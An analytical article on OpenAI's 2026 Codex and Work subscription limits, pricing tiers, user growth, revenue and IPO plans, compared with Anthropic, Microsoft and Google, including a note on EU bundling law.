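In April, before the merger, OpenAI introduced the $100 plan and changed the Plus allowance to support more sessions across the week instead of long sessions in one day, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use* (2026). The new plan gave OpenAI the same $20, $100 and $200 price tiers as Anthropic.

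After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, some subscribers complained that their allowance ran out faster. In the forum thread *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, a programmer wrote that they had rarely come close to the limits with GPT-5.5 but could now get much less done. They had switched to GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI presented it as more efficient.

OpenAI had claimed 54% better token efficiency for Sol, which should have made the allowance last longer. A higher price per token does not seem to explain the complaint, because GPT-5.5 and Sol had the same rates at the time, according to Morph's figures. A model that is more efficient across many tests can still use more tokens on a particular job, for example by reading more files before it starts. The "Medium" effort setting may also involve more work in one model than in another. One person's account is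 not enough to establish which explanation is right or how common the problem was.

On July 12, OpenAI suspended the five-hour limit for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers because demand was stronger than it had expected, eWeek's *OpenAI Temporarily Expands GPT-5.6 Sol Access for Paid Users* reported. It also restored allowances that people had already used. The weekly limit remained, so a subscriber could use up the week's allowance in one sitting.

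OpenAI reset the limits again when Codex and Work reached 7, 8 and 9 million users, and it let users save the 7 million reset for later. According to VibeCodeHQ, Altman had promised in April to reset the limits at each new million users up to 10 million. The July resets were therefore partly a pre-announced promotion that happened to coincide with the complaints.

They were also a response to Anthropic. Huxiu's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), a Chinese account of that week, says the two companies were competing by giving away computing power. Anthropic restored Claude users' allowances on the evening OpenAI released the new app, and kept Claude Code's weekly limits 50% above normal. OpenAI then offered $100 in Codex credits to the first 10,000 people who explained what they liked about GPT-5.6 Sol or why they had switched to it.

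The five-hour limit returned for Plus on August 25. Sottiaux said the limit spread demand for computing more evenly, which let OpenAI keep the weekly allowance generous, according to a 9to5Mac report summarized by Morph. He added that casual users had been "accidentally" using up a week's allowance in one session. Both reasons are plausible. Spreading out usage reduces the number of chips OpenAI needs for its busiest hour.

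OpenAI gave paying subscribers further resets on September 3, 4 and 7 to make up for delays in the release of GPT-6 Astra. Complaints continued, and Morph collected reports from Codex's public issue tracker. One Plus subscriber reported using up the five-hour allowance with Astra in a few short turns while changing 165 lines of code. Astra cost five times as much per token as GPT-6 Sol, which may account for that case. Another subscriber's weekly allowance fell from 21% to zero while they were apparently doing nothing. Model pricing can't explain that drop, but a counting error or a background task could.

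OpenAI says it checks for counting errors, but its support staff do not investigate why someone on a personal plan reached a limit sooner than expected. Subscribers can see which models and recent chats used the most of their allowance, so they can at least find a task that used an unusually large amount.

### The $500 plan and the October reversal

On September 10, a week after the release of Astra, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to Pro 200. It reopened the plan on September 29 at the same price but with a smaller allowance for new subscribers. Existing subscribers were to keep the larger allowance for another month.

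OpenAI introduced Pro 500 the same day. For $500 a month, subscribers get the largest allowance of any Pro plan and Ultrafast, a setting that makes Astra respond faster. Ultrafast uses the allowance at eight times the normal rate, and Fast mode uses it at 2.5 times. A subscriber who leaves Ultrafast on may therefore run out sooner than someone on a cheaper plan.

OpenAI reversed the Pro 200 reduction on October 29, the day the larger allowance was due to end for existing subscribers. It also doubled the Work and Codex allowances on Pro 100 and Pro 500 and increased the Business Premium allowance. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, the Pro 200 allowance doubled only for subscribers who had the smaller one, so existing subscribers kept the allowance that would otherwise have been halved.

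Plus subscribers got no increase. In May, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed the normal allowance as five times that of Plus on the $100 plan and 20 times on the $200 plan. If those multiples still applied in October, Pro 100 now has ten times the Plus allowance for five times the price. Plus is therefore poor value for anyone who regularly runs out, though it is still the cheapest plan with the more capable models.

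### Changes in November and December

In early December, the Pro prices had not changed and Plus still had its five-hour limit. The biggest change was that long tasks on OpenAI's most capable models had become cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for new input and output, and 60% less for cached input. With the token counts from the earlier example, the short task would cost 26% less than on GPT-6 Astra, and the long one 49% less (377 credits instead of 739).

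Pro 200 subscribers can now use Ultrafast with GPT-6.2 Sol, but only in Codex. Business customers can use Fast mode at the normal rate until the end of December, and Ultrafast on the GPT-6.2 models costs half its usual number of purchased credits until the end of February 2027.

OpenAI also has to decide how to charge for agents that run continuously. When it introduced dots on September 29, it did not count their work toward allowances for the first month, and promised to announce terms for each plan afterward. An agent that checks messages all day may use many tokens without its owner asking for anything, so subscribers need to know what it costs to leave one running.

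### What agent work costs OpenAI

Morph estimates that a coding session on GPT-6 Sol costs the customer between 15 and 90 cents, based on its own guesses about token counts multiplied by OpenAI's prices. Morph also sells a tool for reducing token use, so it has an interest in drawing attention to these costs. The estimate can help customers compare plans, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI makes or loses money on a session, because OpenAI's prices don't reveal what the company spends on chips and electricity.

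OpenAI has been more open about its shortage of computing power, which Brockman acknowledged in April. Huxiu reported that when Codex and Work passed 9 million users in July, Sottiaux said the team had been too busy keeping the service stable to announce it promptly.

More efficient software can also let the same chips handle more usage. In late 2025, OpenAI raised Codex limits by 50% for Plus, Business and Edu customers because it was using its chips more efficiently, according to the forum post *Codex Updates*. Similar efficiency gains may have made the October increase possible, but OpenAI could also have had more chips by then or have accepted lower margins to compete with Anthropic.

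One aim of the merger was to turn chat users into heavy agent users, which can increase both OpenAI's revenue and its losses. Suppose, only for illustration, that computing costs OpenAI half its list price. If a Plus subscriber pays $20 and does agent work with a list price of $20, OpenAI spends $10 and keeps $10. If that subscriber moves to Pro 100 and does work with a list price of $240, OpenAI receives $100, five times as much as before, but spends $120 and loses $20.

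The real numbers could be much better or worse. Many subscribers use only part of their allowance, and the weekly limit caps how much OpenAI can lose on the others. Cheaper models also reduce costs, unless people respond by giving the agent more work.

OpenAI takes less risk with customers who pay per token, including some Enterprise customers. If its prices exceed its computing costs, each additional task from these customers adds to its profit, so it has no reason to make them wait five hours.

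## Adoption, revenue and rival apps since the release

By mid-October 2026, more than 40 million people a week were using Codex or Work, compared with just over 5 million for Codex alone when the new app came out in July. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, then stopped growing in October and November. The merged app probably contributed to the rise, but its effect is hard to measure because OpenAI released it on the same day as a new model and suspended its five-hour usage limit three days later.

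### User figures from February to October

Codex was growing quickly well before the merger. Sottiaux said it had fewer than a million weekly users in February, according to Dong Jing's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. By June 2 it had more than 5 million, over six times as many as when the Codex desktop app launched, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About 20% were knowledge workers, such as analysts and office staff, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers.

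Growth then seems to have slowed. When OpenAI released the new app five weeks later, it still said Codex had "more than 5 million" weekly users. Three days later, it began announcing combined totals for Codex and Work. 鲍 reported in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍* that the combined total reached 10 million on July 21, nearly double the number at the start of the month.

The biggest increase came between late July and late September. At its developer conference, OpenAI announced more than 35 million weekly users of the two products, 1.2 billion for ChatGPT as a whole, and 2.5 million business customers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The 40 million figure comes from 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in Every about the history of Codex.

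| Date in 2026 | Products counted | Users |
|---|---|---|
| February | Codex | Under 1 million |
| Late March | Codex | Over 2 million |
| May | Codex | Over 4 million |
| June 2 | Codex | Over 5 million |
| July 9 | Codex | Over 5 million, including over 1 million using it outside software development |
| July 12 | Codex and Work | 6 million |
| July 13 | Codex and Work | Over 7 million |
| By July 15 | Codex and Work | 8 million |
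| By July 16 | Codex and Work | 9 million |
| July 21 | Codex and Work | 10 million |
| September 29 | Codex and Work | Over 35 million |
| Mid-October | Codex and Work | Over 40 million |

In March, Codex had one user for every 450 ChatGPT users. By October, Codex and Work had about one for every 30. OpenAI had wanted to introduce ChatGPT's audience to agents and was clearly doing so, although the great majority still used only chat.

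The growth was less of a break with the earlier trend than the July headlines suggested. Codex users multiplied by six in the four months from February to June. At that rate, its 5 million users would have become 30 million by early October and about 38 million by the middle of the month, only a little below the reported totals. However, few products keep up such a pace as they get larger, and Codex's growth already seemed to be slowing in June, so the July release may have revived it.

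*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analyzed Codex usage in the first half of 2026 and found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since January. At OpenAI itself, Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. The researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, but they had access to usage records that outsiders can't see. All their data predate the merger, so people were already moving from chat to agents when the two were in separate programs.

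### What the July figures count

On July 12, OpenAI began including a second product, the three-day-old Work, in its user total, so later figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI has not given separate figures for Work in these announcements. Huxiu noted at the time that the company had also not explained what period the July totals covered or what counted as an active user. Dong described the July totals as weekly, like the earlier Codex figures and the later combined totals.

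The definition matters because the app initially opened in Work for ChatGPT users, who could also ask ordinary questions there. If OpenAI counted everyone who sent a message in Work, some of the new agent users were people who wanted to chat but could not find where to do it.

Some existing Codex users tried Work after their app updated. If OpenAI simply added the two products' user totals, it counted these people twice.

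Existing Codex users could account for most of the July totals but not most of the October total. Codex had fewer than 6 million weekly users just before the release. If OpenAI counted each person once, at least 34 million of the 40 million users in October had not been using Codex weekly in early July, even if all the earlier users stayed.

OpenAI could settle most of this with data it must already have. It could report how many people in the total used only Codex, only Work or both, and how many in each group had used Codex in the month before July 9. It could also report how many of the people who first tried Work in July were still using it in October. A separate count for the desktop app would help too, because Work is also available on the website and phones, so the 40 million can include people who have never installed the merged app.

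### Revenue

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish full accounts, so most of its revenue figures come from people who have seen them. Reports often use annualized revenue, also called run-rate revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI calculates this by combining income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of what customers will spend on usage.

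OpenAI's annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and over $25 billion at the end of February, according to The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports*. In mid-August it was about to pass $40 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion at the end of September, based on sources familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI later told investors that the figure had been about $50 billion, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026). *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributed part of the difference to accounting treatment.

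The lower figure fits better with what OpenAI earned. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the second quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier. Annualized revenue of $30 billion in July, $40 billion in August and $50 billion in September, for example, would mean monthly revenue of $2.5 billion, $3.3 billion and $4.2 billion, which adds up to $10 billion. To end the quarter at $70 billion, OpenAI would have had to earn $5.8 billion in September and only $4.2 billion in July and August together.

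Annualized revenue then stopped growing. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below OpenAI's internal target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). Advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annualized $3 billion, about 6% of the total.

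OpenAI also continued to spend far more than it earned. Its adjusted operating loss rose from about $10 billion in the second quarter to about $10.9 billion in the third, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Some reports described the fall relative to revenue as an improvement, while *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) focused on the larger dollar loss. Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter, probably because that figure includes costs that the adjusted one leaves out.

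### Business customers

OpenAI had aimed for its business revenue to match its consumer revenue by the end of 2026, and it reached that goal early. In March, businesses provided just over 40% of total revenue. On November 4, Brockman said at a Wall Street Journal conference that they now provided most of it (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Blake wrote that their share had passed 50% in the third quarter.

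The growth rates support this. According to Mills, business revenue more than doubled between the start of July and late September, while total revenue rose by more than 70%. At those rates, a business share of 43% in July would have grown to just over 50%. Consumer revenue would also have grown by almost half, so business revenue overtook it by growing faster, not because consumers were leaving.

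This is one of the clearest successes since the merger, though OpenAI's business revenue also includes API sales, and API customers don't need the desktop app.

### Anthropic over the same months

Anthropic grew even faster in the spring, and its revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter. The table's second-quarter figures are estimates, calculated from the third-quarter revenue and growth rates reported by The Straits Times.

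| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue in February | Over $25 billion | $14 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue | About $6.7 billion | About $11.6 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Growth from second to third quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |

The Straits Times noted that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the gap between them is less certain than it looks in the table. Their growth rates are probably easier to compare. Anthropic's growth rate had fallen sharply from more than 140% in the second quarter, which is why OpenAI appeared to be catching up.

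OpenAI had stopped falling further behind Anthropic only in percentage terms. It earned about 58% as much as Anthropic in the second quarter and 59% in the third, but the dollar gap widened from about $5 billion to $7 billion. Whatever effect the new app had on sales, OpenAI still earned less than Anthropic, whose success had prompted the plan.

### The delayed share sale

OpenAI had filed confidentially for a public share sale by early June, according to *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026). A confidential filing lets regulators examine a company's accounts before the public can see them.

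On September 15, Altman ruled out holding the sale in 2026, and OpenAI is now aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic went public first, in November, and raised $81 billion. On December 4 its shares were trading 45% above their initial price, which Forlini thought could be a good sign for OpenAI if it can improve its own results.

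OpenAI has been raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. It reduced its target for the round from $30 billion to $20 billion after some investors cut back, according to 金融界's *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026). It had raised the first $11 billion by November but was struggling to raise the rest.

OpenAI does not urgently need the money. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, and a source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. But 박 reports that OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade, which it cannot pay for with its present cash and revenue. The delay may also postpone Amazon's conditional $35 billion.

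OpenAI's planned IPO has changed how the company measures success. In a December 3 memo, Brockman told staff that near-term revenue was now the most important measure, and that weekly users were a "proxy metric" that would "require a second step to turn into revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). He also told them to plan around six months instead of two years.

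The July user milestones measured only the first step in Brockman's terms. OpenAI includes Work and Codex in its free plan, and a person who tries the agent for free raises OpenAI's costs immediately but adds subscription revenue only by upgrading.

### What caused the growth

Journalists explained the July surge in different ways. Huxiu credited mainly GPT-5.6's abilities and, to a lesser extent, the looser limits. 鲍 credited the launch of Work. Dong wrote that the new model set off the growth and that combining the products made them easier to start using. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) attributed the rise in revenue to GPT-5.6 Sol and Work together. These explanations are all plausible, but the changes they cite happened within a few days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

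Altman said on July 14 that use of OpenAI's agents had grown to 2.5 times its level a week earlier. Over roughly the same period, the number of users rose from just over 5 million to about 8 million, a factor of about 1.6, so average use per person rose by about half. A merged app might bring in more people, but it gives someone who already had Codex little reason to use it more. A better model does give them a reason, as does removing a limit that used to stop people after a few hours. This suggests that GPT-5.6 and the promotion contributed more than the merged app to the rise in use per person, although Altman did not say how OpenAI measured use.

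OpenAI had not prepared for so much demand. Traffic in the first 48 hours was about twice the previous peak, according to Dong. By July 12, Sottiaux's team had made the models run more efficiently, which gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity. The team had also cut the context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 because the larger one had caused unexpected billing problems. Some of the early growth in token use may therefore have come from the larger context window rather than from people giving the agent more work.

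The merger more plausibly explains the later growth. The total more than tripled between July 21 and September 29, even though the suspended limit returned for Plus subscribers in August and the excitement over GPT-5.6 must have faded. By late September, hundreds of millions of people had an agent inside a product they already used every week. But most of them use ChatGPT on the web or a phone, and OpenAI could have added Work there without changing the Codex app. The merged desktop app itself may therefore have contributed much less than the new mode.

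GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, could have drawn in many of the new users, but OpenAI announced too few user totals between July and late September to show whether growth sped up after the release. Astra also used up a Plus subscriber's allowance quickly, so it was a less obvious attraction for beginners than for people who already paid for a lot of agent work.

OpenAI could separate the effects of the model and the new mode better than anyone outside the company. It offered GPT-5.6 from July 9 but left Work off by default for Enterprise and education customers for two weeks. Some administrators presumably turned Work on at once, while others waited. If agent use rose equally in both groups, the model was probably responsible. If it rose much more where Work was on, the new mode accounts for more of the increase. The administrators who acted first may have had the most enthusiastic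 employees, so OpenAI would have to compare workspaces that had used Codex at similar rates before July.

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* linked the rebound in revenue to demand for OpenAI's recent models and business products, and The Straits Times also cited large price cuts. In the following two months, OpenAI improved the merged app and the number of agent users passed 40 million, but revenue did not grow. The app was therefore probably not the main reason revenue grew in the summer.

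The Journal's sources blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. According to Forlini, one early tester was very impressed by its computer use but "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. But GPT-6.2 came out in November, so it cannot explain a flat October. Competition from cheaper models may also have contributed. Another possible cause is that OpenAI doubled some Pro allowances on October 29, which gave those subscribers less need to buy credits.

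### How rivals combined their apps

Anthropic arrived at a similar design earlier and more gradually. It released the Claude desktop app in October 2024 as a chat program, then added Claude Code in November 2025 and Cowork in January 2026. The app therefore combined chat, office tasks and code six months before OpenAI's release, and 鲍 compared Work directly to Cowork. As in ChatGPT, users still choose between separate modes. For browsing, Anthropic made a Chrome extension instead of starting with its own browser, and OpenAI ended up with a similar approach after closing Atlas.

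Microsoft started with office software. In January 2025 it turned its Microsoft 365 app, a hub for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, into the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, with an AI chatbot at the center. Consumers then had a separate Copilot app, and programmers had GitHub Copilot in their code editors. In March 2026 Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks that it developed with Anthropic. Microsoft's agents have an advantage at companies that already keep their documents and email with Microsoft, because those companies do not have to connect that data to an outside service.

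Google added its Gemini assistant to Chrome for American desktop users in September 2025, and in January 2026 it gave paying subscribers an agent that could carry out tasks on websites. It released its coding program, Antigravity, as a separate download in November 2025. OpenAI instead combined chat with coding and gave up its separate browser.

OpenAI's app covers a wider range of work than Google's browser assistant did at launch, but OpenAI owns neither the office programs nor the browser that most of its users rely on, so it has to reach them through plugins, an extension and computer use. Microsoft and Google can offer people an agent without asking them to install anything.

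### Bundling and competition law

The European Commission has already objected to one bundle of workplace software. In June 2024 it told Microsoft that the company may have broken EU law by including Teams, its chat and video program, in its Office subscriptions. The Commission was concerned that Microsoft was using its strength in office software to give Teams an advantage over rivals such as Slack. In September 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft, including one to offer the same subscriptions without Teams at a lower price.

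A rival could make a similar argument about ChatGPT, since OpenAI uses a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users to promote its coding and office agents and puts all three in one download. The argument would be harder to win because the Commission's case depended on Microsoft's dominance in office software, and OpenAI earns less than Anthropic in the market for AI at work. People can also install Claude alongside ChatGPT in a few minutes. The Teams case is a more direct warning to Microsoft and Google, whose agents come with software that many employers would struggle to replace.
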